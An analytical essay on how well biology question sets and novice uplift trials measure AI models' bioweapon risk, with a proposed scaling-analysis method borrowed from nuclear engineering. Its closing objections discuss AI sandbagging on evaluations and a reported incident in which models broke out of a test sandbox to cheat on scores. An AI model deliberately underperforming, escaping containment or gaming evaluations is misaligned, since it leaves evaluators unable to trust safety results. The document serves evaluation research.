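These scores understate how much the experts knew. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is q⁵. By this formula, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 58%, the figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), corresponds to about 90%.

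Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They found the VCT more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. This seems right for detecting dangerous ability, because guessing and exam technique help much less on the VCT, and troubleshooting is closer to what an attacker would need. When the VCT came out in 2025, the leading language model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

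A low score on the VCT is much weaker evidence of inability. The virologists who averaged 22% can presumably do virology, so someone can have the practical skill and still fail most of the questions. A language model that scored 20% might likewise give a novice useful help.

### Novices working at a computer

A question set tests the language model alone, whereas uplift depends on what people can do with the model. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found the early research on uplift immature, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. They also judged that the evidence did not show an immediate risk from the systems of the time. Their judgment about risk is now out of date because the systems have changed so much, but their criticism of the methods was fair.

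In Anthropic's planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group used basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One unusually able person can noticeably change the average in groups this small, and a good plan on paper may still fail in practice. Even so, the Institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined in July 2025.

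Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using language models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without language models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

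The table gives average scores as percentages. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the same format as the VCT and covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Long-Form Virology is a longer design exercise.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with language models | Experts without language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
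| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A biology coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, language models had a large effect on novices' overall accuracy, which rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to about 17%. The paper reports that novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this figure, but it is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

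In the Long-Form Virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper on which the exercise depended, and the two groups scored about the same. This suggests that language models may have helped elsewhere partly by finding the right information. The evidence is limited because the team also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

All the results on question sets come from the same ten people. Each worked under both conditions, so differences in ability matter less, but the group may not resemble other novices. Most of the people doing written tasks were in-person staff, and some participants had experience testing language models. Participants could also copy an expert-written question into a model almost word for word, whereas a novice in a laboratory has no such question to copy. About 80% of the participants with language models got direct answers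 to key questions this way.

Even with ready-made questions, people using models often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the novices using them scored 42.2%. On a separate molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants probably rejected correct answers.

### A randomized trial in the laboratory

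In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet with language models and 76 to use it without them. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

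Between June and August 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a stand-in for a dangerous one. It was a modified adeno-associated virus, which scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants were given only goals, so they had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

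The group with language models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions matter more than usual because the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

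The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%).

The groups differed more on cell growing, which 68.8% of people with language models completed, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with language models also finished the task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

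In the transcripts, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why the advantage was uneven. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a culture or what healthy cells look like.

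The work in the trial was easier than a real project. Participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and completed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or finish such a project alone.

### Why nine completions cannot rule out uplift

If language models made no difference, each of the nine people who completed the core sequence would have been about equally likely to come from either group. If the models doubled a person's chance of success, each would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the language-model group. Even then, four or fewer of the nine would come from that group about 14% of the time. Two more successes in the language-model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

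Hong and colleagues planned their trial around completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. In a related study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team later used a statistical model to combine results across tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 means people did better with language models.

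| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed completion of the core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Modelled completion of the core sequence | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Modelled success on a typical task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two estimates differ because the statistical model uses data from all five tasks, including those that many more people completed. This makes good use of limited data, but it assumes that success at growing cells helps predict success at the harder tasks. The team also ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered outcome.

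Hong and colleagues conclude that language models probably did not improve success on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. That is a high upper limit for a safety claim. A ratio of 2.62 would raise the completion rate for the core sequence from 6.6% to about 17%.

To claim that uplift is negligible, a developer should first decide how much uplift would be acceptable, then show that the top of the interval is below that limit. If the limit were a ratio of 1.5 and 6.6% of each group completed the sequence, a trial would need about 660 people per group, nearly nine times as many as this one. Researchers could use fewer people if they allowed more time or chose tasks that more novices can complete.

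No laboratory trial with 2026 systems appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the 153-person trial for laboratory work. Participants in that trial did not get GPT-5 until August 2025, when much of the trial was over.

### Comparing question scores with laboratory results

Hong and colleagues chose their language models partly because they did well on the VCT and similar tests. The strongest models could beat most virologists at answering virology questions, but they did not enable many novices to produce a virus in eight weeks. A high VCT score is therefore not enough to show that a system gives novices effective practical help. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not notice wrong advice, whereas an expert can spot it and ask a better question.

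The difference between the two novice studies can't be attributed to the move from questions to laboratory work alone, because the studies also differed in their models and participants. Nuclear engineers try to isolate such an effect with counterpart tests, which run the same accident in different facilities. The systems in the two studies overlapped, but Hong's participants used models without safety classifiers and received newer models during the trial. Zhang's results on question sets came from ten people, some of them experienced in testing language models, while Hong's came from 153 novices, mostly students.

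The two tests also measured success differently. Answering a quarter of the questions on the VCT was an above-average result, but a participant who completed two of the three core laboratory tasks counted as a failure. The laboratory results look more favourable to language models when measured step by step. The difference in scoring therefore explains part of the apparent gap, although the advantage in the laboratory was still modest.

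The gap is even harder to interpret for 2026 systems, because comparing Mythos 5.1's VCT score with the 2025 laboratory trial adds a year of progress to the other differences. A cleaner experiment would use the same people and systems throughout. Before each laboratory task, participants would answer practical questions about it, with or without a language model, and the model would answer the same questions alone. Researchers could then see how much of the model's advantage disappears when a person uses it, and how much more disappears when that person has to do the work by hand.

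### Tests that understate what a system can do

The comparison so far suggests that question scores overstate practical danger. An inability argument is more vulnerable to scores that understate the danger, which can happen in several ways.

Refusals can lower a model's score without making it less capable. In tests of a pre-release model, SecureBio found that two older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than the new model. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets half of the rest right, its raw score is 20%, but an attacker who gets round the refusals might get correct answers closer to 50% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the questions a model refuses may not be typical.

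Evaluators can also underestimate a system by testing it without the software or people it would be used with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes evidence that additional software can make a system more capable than the language model alone, and can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. People can have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Zhang's novices scored 27.8% with language models, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of the questions online and the team stopped collecting data on that test early, which weakens this evidence.

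Experts can also overestimate how hard a task is for people. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because scientists usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half the people with only the internet succeeded. If a developer had argued that a language model could not help an attacker because it could not teach this skill, the argument would have failed, since many novices did not need the model for that part.

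In none of these cases is a developer known to have declared a dangerous system safe because of a low score. Such an error would be hard to document, because nobody could confirm it without seeing the system help with a real weapon. But a developer can check for refusals, missing software and wrong assumptions about novices before relying on a low score.

### How developers use these tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, reports tests of a new model. The two names refer to the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new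 type.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it cannot be fully confident. Three automated tests inform this decision, and they do not include WMDP or LAB-Bench. On the VCT, Anthropic considers a score notable if it is at or above the expert average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two long virology exercises, the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. To limit refusals, Anthropic took several of the model's scores from an earlier version of it without the usual safety training.

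Small differences on these tests mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for the VCT, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, so the update alone reversed their order. All these scores are far above the expert average, so the test can still support a warning, but it is little help in judging which of the newest models is more dangerous.

The third test measures whether a model can design DNA that would pass a supplier's safety screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic does not present this as evidence that the model lacks the ability. It warns that automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, and it plans to drop the test. This is a good decision, since errors in both directions make even a very low score hard to interpret.

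Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, so it no longer makes an inability argument for known weapons and relies on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. It still makes an inability argument for CB-2, based mainly on expert judgment. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

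The experts found that Mythos 5.1's output rarely contained new ideas, overstated how well its plans would work, and included mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would notice. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist for a novice. They are less reassuring about CB-2, because a well-resourced team would probably include people who could catch some of those mistakes.

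Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five specialised in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to establish that non-specialists can match specialists. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the model cannot close this gap, and the exercise does not support that claim.

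Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2. Its argument about CB-2 relies largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. This reasoning works for one small step, but several small steps could add up to a large one. NRC staff had a similar concern about reusing the AP600 tests for the more powerful AP1000. A developer could guard against gradual build-up by comparing every new model with the same human specialists as well as with its predecessor.

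Another developer used only the VCT's text questions, on which experts averaged 21.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against applying the results to the whole test.

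## Applying scaling analysis to a proxy hazard test

A warning that a test covers only part of a task does not show how much the missing part matters. Nuclear engineers try to estimate the size of such gaps, and a developer could attempt the same for a hazard test. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for this, so the steps below are an untried adaptation of the nuclear ones:

1. Name the figure of merit, the result that decides safety.
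2. Split the target task into the abilities it requires.
3. Rank the abilities by how much they affect the result.
4. Measure how much the proxy exercises each ability.
5. Estimate the distortion.
6. Compare results from tests at different distances from the real task.
7. State the remaining uncertainty.

In an invented example, a developer wants to claim that a language model gives novices little help with a long laboratory project. The developer's evidence is the model's low score on a set of multiple-choice questions.

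### The outcome and the person

A reactor analysis produces one number, such as peak cladding temperature, and a hazard test needs an equally definite figure of merit. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, adopts the principle that validity applies to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. For example, a WMDP score might be a fair basis for comparing two unlearning methods but a poor one for claiming that a model lacks a hazardous capability.

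The figure of merit also depends on who is using the system. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, advises evaluators to name the harmful outcome, its threshold, who is involved and the obstacle that the AI system weakens. It compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder. A state laboratory has staff, equipment and materials that a novice lacks, so the same model could matter much more to one than to the other.

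In the invented example, the figure of merit could be how much the share of novices who finish the project within six months rises when they have the model and a search engine instead of a search engine alone. The developer might set the limit at five percentage points.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, U, which is people's performance with the AI system divided by their performance without it. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks that use different scoring scales. But U is 5 whether completion rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, and most people would worry far more about the second rise. If nobody succeeds without the system, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given people a new ability. In a small trial, a single lucky success could trigger that warning. A developer would do better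 to report both completion rates along with the ratio.

### Why the weights are judgements

Experts next list the abilities that the project requires, much as a PIRT panel lists the phenomena in a reactor accident. The four in the example are recalling facts, planning the work, diagnosing why a step failed, and helping someone do the work by hand (practical execution). The experts judge that recall and planning each account for 20% of the model's effect on success, and diagnosis and execution 30% each.

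These weights are opinions expressed as numbers. A heater has a definite share of the warming in a tank because the effects of heaters and leaks add up, but the effects of abilities may not. If a project needs both planning and diagnosis to succeed, removing either one destroys the whole effect. Each would then account for 100% of the success, and no measurement could divide the credit between them.

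The weights also depend on the attacker, so a developer needs a separate set for each kind. A trained biologist already knows most of the facts, so the model's recall would add almost nothing. If the recall weight falls to zero and the others keep their proportions, planning rises to 25%, and diagnosis and execution rise to 37.5% each.

A trial on a harmless project could make the weights less arbitrary. Researchers could give different groups of novices expert help with a single ability each and see how many more of them finish. If 10% of novices finish without help, and expert help adds two percentage points for recall, two for planning, three for diagnosis and three for execution, the gains are in the proportions 20, 20, 30 and 30. But measuring gains this small would take thousands of participants. The experts would also have to judge whether the abilities matter in similar proportions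 for the dangerous project.

### Measuring which abilities the questions exercise

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for rating what a question demands. It has 18 rating scales for reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and other demands. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and has written descriptions and sample questions for each level. GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

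Many benchmarks did not isolate what their designers meant to measure. A civil service examination intended to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a very good one.

These ratings are judgements too. Five people rated a sample, and their agreement on the 18 scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 on an index where 0.70 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's ratings matched the group's agreed ratings well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.94, but Zhou and colleagues point out that there are no true values to check either the people or the model against. The scales also leave out most of what a laboratory requires, since they cover only text and include few tasks that involve acting in an environment.

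Evaluators should record the difficulty of the questions separately. Microsoft's summary of *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one. To support a claim that a model can't do a task, the questions must be no harder than the task itself. If the project requires diagnosis at level 3 and the questions are at level 5, a model could fail nearly all of them and still give useful help.

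Suppose the raters in the invented example find that 90% of what the question set tests is recall and the other 10% is diagnosis.

### From distortion to a range of outcomes

The table applies the H2TS formula, in which distortion is the difference between the target's value and the test's value, divided by the target's value. All the figures are invented.

| Ability | Share of the target task | Share of the question set | Distortion | Difference in percentage points |
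|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 90% | −350% | −70 |
| Planning | 20% | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Diagnosing failures | 30% | 10% | 67% | 20 |
| Practical execution | 30% | 0% | 100% | 30 |

A distortion of −350% means recall counts for 4.5 times as much in the test as in the task. A distortion of 100% means the questions give no information about that ability. As with reactors, a smaller distortion can be more worrying. The two values of 100% weaken an inability claim more than the −350% does, because they leave half of the target task untested.

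The values for planning and execution are also the most reliable in the table. Because the question set leaves both out, their distortion is 100% for any weights above zero. The other values depend on the exact weights. If the experts had given recall 30% and diagnosis 20%, the distortion would be −200% for recall and 50% for diagnosis. A developer can therefore learn something useful from this step even if the experts never agree on the weights.

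To see how the distortion affects the figure of merit, suppose that the abilities do add up and that each is scored from 0% to 100%. One model had most of the relevant facts filtered out of its training data. It scores 10% on recall, 80% on planning, 60% on diagnosis and 50% on execution. Another model had no special treatment and is generally weaker. It scores 90% on recall, 30% on planning, 30% on diagnosis and 20% on execution.

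| Invented model | Score on the question set | Score on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 15% | 51% |
| Unfiltered and weaker | 84% | 39% |

The question set makes the filtered model look much safer, although it would be the better helper.

A developer who has only the question score cannot know the model's other abilities, but can calculate the range of values on the target task consistent with that score. With a score of 15%, the value could be from 3%, if the model has no skill at planning or execution, to 81%, if it is perfect at planning, execution and diagnosis. Even with a score of zero, the value could be as high as 50%. Running more questions of the same kind would not narrow this range, because sampling error does not cause it.

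If separate tests show that the model scores 10% on planning and 10% on execution, the range narrows from 3–81% to 8–36%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about diagnosis, so the developer should test that next, as engineers do when a facility distorts an important process.

The result changes if the model itself must supply every ability. A model that knew none of the facts would then be no help, so a recall score of zero would be strong evidence of inability. But a user can often look up a missing fact or paste a document into the conversation, so the developer would first have to show that the user could not get the facts elsewhere.

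### How prediction weakens with distance

Evaluators could run their own counterpart tests by giving the same systems a question set, a written troubleshooting exercise, a planning task for people working with the model, and a laboratory trial with a harmless organism. If a system looks weak on every test, including the one closest to the real task, the inability claim is much stronger than if it rests on the question set alone. If the system looks more capable as the tests become more realistic, the developer should expect it to be even more capable at the real task, though the emergency cooling tests show that such a trend can reverse.

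Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly predictions get worse with distance. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program to use the demand ratings to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

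| Questions being predicted | Average for 15 models | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From tasks not in the training data | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| From benchmarks not in the training data | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The drop is moderate, which is encouraging. But the unfamiliar benchmarks were still sets of text questions, so the step from them to a laboratory project is much larger than any step in the table. The bigger drop for o1, the strongest model, is also concerning because inability arguments matter most for strong models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail.

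Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. But in the 2025 version of the paper, the values close to 0.88 for these models come from familiar tasks and measure the ordering of pairs, not the percentage of correct predictions.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used 100 short questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks to predict how well language models would do at longer work, such as repairing software or answering questions that require web searches. For each of 14 models, they chose the questions using the other 13 and then predicted that model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and put pairs of models in the right order about 84% of the time. The method cost less than 1% as much as the full tests.

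This helps anyone who wants a cheap test of an ordinary model. However, one benchmark asks models to repair software from written descriptions, and 65 of the 100 questions chosen as a proxy for it involved images. These questions probably worked because they separate strong models from weak ones, and strong models tend to be better at everything. A proxy can therefore predict well even if it tests different abilities from the benchmark, as long as the two sets of abilities rise and fall together.

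Filtering and unlearning are meant to break that link by removing one ability and leaving the rest. Song and colleagues warn that their errors may grow when a model differs substantially from the ones used to choose the questions. A filtered model would differ in this way, so a developer could not use the 3.8-point error as the uncertainty in a safety claim about it. The developer would need to know which abilities each question exercises, which the distortion table is meant to show.

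### Placing tasks in a common space

Vaccaro and colleagues have published the proposal closest to a scaling analysis. They propose describing every task by its position in a common space, so that anyone can calculate how far a proxy is from the task of concern. In their illustration, each task gets 18 numbers. Four describe the thinking involved, such as its complexity and how long the work takes. Six describe knowledge, four describe resources and four describe risk, such as how reversible the harm would be. A formula multiplies the two tasks' numbers together, weights them by importance and produces a similarity score.

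Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example compares making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which a second formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say they assumed the constants in that formula for illustration. With those constants, a similarity of zero would still give a 68% chance of validity, and a similarity of 1 would give only 91%, so the example illustrates the calculation but doesn't support the 88% figure.

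The similarity formula also needs work. In the printed version, doubling all the importance weights halves the similarity, even though their relative importance hasn't changed. A standard correction would fix this. The choice of 18 dimensions is harder to settle, and Vaccaro and colleagues leave it to future experiments and expert advice.

Their more important requirement is that a proxy predict results on similar safe tasks, with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before researchers use it to draw conclusions about a dissimilar dangerous task. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction explains, and "out-of-sample" means that researchers check the prediction on cases they did not use to build it. The spread of the remaining errors is √(1 − R²) times the original spread. For an R² of 0.25, this is about 0.87 times, so the proxy narrows the spread by only about 13%.

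| R² | Correlation | Reduction in the spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 68% |

Suppose the share of novices who complete a task varies between AI systems with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If an evaluator always guesses the average, their errors will have the same standard deviation. Using a proxy that barely meets the requirement reduces the standard deviation of the errors to about 17 points.

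This level of accuracy is too low to support a claim of inability. If proxy scores and real capability both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 (an R² of 0.25), a system one standard deviation below average on the proxy still has about a 28% chance of being more capable than average. That R² may be respectable in behavioural science, where researchers want to know whether two things are related at all, but a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous system needs accuracy much closer to the bottom row of the table.

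The appendix of the paper sets an even lower standard, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. This correlation is between uplift on proxies and uplift on their targets, and researchers cannot measure uplift on the most dangerous targets. They could use pairs of harmless tasks instead. If the true correlation were 0.25, they would need about 60 pairs for the 95% interval to typically exclude zero, and each pair requires two trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of AI assistance on harmful tasks. Four did not give the number of participants, and only one made its data available.

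Still, the proposal has a clear advantage over informal claims that a proxy is "representative", because researchers can state how similar two tasks are, predict the results and find out if they were wrong. Other parts of the paper can be used now. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI system alone and people with the system, which separates the system's own performance from its effect on people's performance. They also want developers to support safety claims with equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within a limit set in advance.

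They suggest designing trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a ratio of 5. The high chance of detection makes sense because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But a fivefold increase seems too large to be the smallest effect that matters. The novice laboratory trial put the upper limit for a typical task at about 2.6, which was still too high to call the uplift negligible.

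### Publishing and defending the assumptions

Developers may have to decide about a model long before anyone has validated a common task space. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a rule regulators could apply in the meantime. Developers who rely on evaluations would have to publish the assumptions behind them, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts.

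For an existing model, they list three main assumptions: the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways of doing harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. A proxy is valid only if success on it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. In the invented example, most of the questions fail this condition, because a novice who can look up facts does not need a model that recalls them.

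Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, but do not see how they could for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by a route no human would take. They also say many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so their rule could stop much current work. People who think the risk is small will find that excessive. The requirement to publish and defend the assumptions is easier to accept, since an applicant for a reactor licence must already do this for a scaled test. A distortion table would give the outside experts specific claims to examine.

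Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, show where such a table would fit in a complete safety case. Their template, which covers computer attacks, starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk and divides it into scenarios, such as a technical non-expert finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Each scenario leads to proxy tasks, and each proxy task leads to evaluation results. At every level, the developer states the claim, the argument and the evidence, along with "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false.

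The template uses one set of capture-the-flag exercises for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them. A score below the pass mark on either set is supposed to mean that the scenario is of no concern. The developer has to show that the tasks are adequate and, separately, that the pass marks are. One defeater is that combined scores may hide interactions between skills. For example, a system might do poorly at exploiting unfamiliar weaknesses that evaluators give it, but better with ones it has found and analysed itself. Averages for the two skills would not reveal this. Evaluators could check for it by including some exercises that require both skills.

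Goemans and colleagues assume several claims without evidence, including that the tasks and pass marks cover everything relevant to the proxy's adequacy. A ranked list of abilities, with reasons, would at least let reviewers look for omissions. Their template also treats each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that developers assign probabilities instead. For example, if a safety case needs five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

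### Objections to the comparison

The most basic objection is that AI has no balance equations. Engineers derive dimensionless groups from laws that every reactor obeys, but no such law connects a model's skill at diagnosis with its user's success. This is a serious limitation because balance equations help engineers notice omissions. If they miss a heat leak, the energy entering and leaving a tank will not add up. The shares in the invented example add up to 100% even if the experts have forgotten something, so the total cannot reveal an omission.

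But engineers also do useful work without equations, as in expert rankings and dimensional analysis. Evaluators can borrow these techniques and look for omissions in other ways. For example, if ability ratings predict a model's results well on most tasks but badly on one kind, the list may be missing an ability. The procedure is then best described as an organised expert review with some arithmetic, and a developer who called it a derivation would mislead the regulator.

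Abilities may also appear abruptly. Emergency cooling water behaved differently in a full-size reactor vessel than in smaller ones, and no calculation based on the smaller ones would have revealed this. Barnett and Thiergart similarly worry that the abilities developers hope will serve as warning signs might appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, or so shortly before them that no test falls in between.

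Some of this abruptness comes from how evaluators score a task. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 0.5% of projects, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 61%. Evaluators who record only completed projects will see a sudden jump, so they should also score the steps to anticipate it. Scoring steps won't help them anticipate a truly new ability, such as a way of doing the project that skips most of the steps. The only reliable protection against that is to test every new model on the closest tasks available, without assuming that it resembles the last one.

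A pressure vessel keeps nearly the same shape throughout its life, but after a system is tested, users learn to ask it better questions and programmers write better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system may acquire a missing skill from material in its instructions. A system that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore succeed once given a good manual.

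Nuclear regulators deal with change by reviewing the evidence again, as they did when Westinghouse raised the power of its reactor design. AI evaluators could give each result an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public rankings for new techniques and setting pass marks cautious enough that a system that passes would not become dangerous with moderately better tools. They also want evaluators to keep refining prompts and software until further effort brings little gain. Vaccaro and colleagues would vary such conditions within the trial, for instance by giving participants more training or the system more computing time. These measures are sensible for a model that stays on the developer's computers. If the developer has published the model for download, nobody can withdraw it when the result expires, so the first test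 needs a much larger safety margin.

Evaluators call it sandbagging when an AI system underperforms on purpose. Nuclear testing has no equivalent, because steam does not behave differently when it is being measured. Sandbagging would also defeat a comparison between tests, since a system that recognises every test could score low on all of them. The consistently low scores would then look like strong evidence of inability.

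In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive evaluators in this way. That judgement now looks dated. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models were trying to raise their scores, whereas sandbagging lowers them, but evaluators can no longer assume that a system will simply attempt the task it is given.

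Fine-tuning on examples of success can make a reluctant system show what it can do. Goemans and colleagues note that this might fail because the examples may be poor or the training may not carry over to new problems. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning cannot bring out an ability for which humans have no examples. A scaling analysis does not solve these problems, and it can support a claim of inability only after the developer has separate evidence that the system was trying.

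Evaluators may not help a novice build a weapon to see whether a question set was right, so the final objection is that they can never carry out the full-scale check. They can instead run a harmless project that is as long and difficult as the dangerous one. German researchers did something similar when they settled the question of emergency cooling with a full-size vessel that contained no fuel, which reproduced the process in question without the danger. The harmless project would test planning, diagnosis and execution at full difficulty, but it would not test the dangerous facts or reveal whether the dangerous project needs some skill that the harmless one does not.

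### Substitutes for the full-scale check

A held-back question set can cover some of the dangerous facts. The 122 private biology questions behind WMDP show this is possible, but the set was too small to rule out considerable remaining knowledge. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error at 65% accuracy would fall from about 8.5 percentage points to about 3. The set's holders would have to limit how often developers could use it, because a developer who sees enough scores can tune a model to the questions without reading them. A private set with the same format as the public one would also have the same distortion. In the invented example, 1,000 more recall questions would leave planning and execution untested.

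Government testers may have secret information about how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed. This would help most with the weights, which outside experts can only guess. CSIS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI systems, to work with defence, energy and health agencies on tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without a model. It also calls for controlled biological facilities, access for independent evaluators, and new tests when a model's performance changes significantly.

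If a government agency kept its test tasks secret, outsiders would have to trust a result they could not examine. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing its method, the sample sizes and the limits it applied. Government testing would also be incomplete. CSIS accepts that no safe test can perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory or a real crisis, and most governments have agreed never to develop biological weapons, so they cannot run the complete task either.

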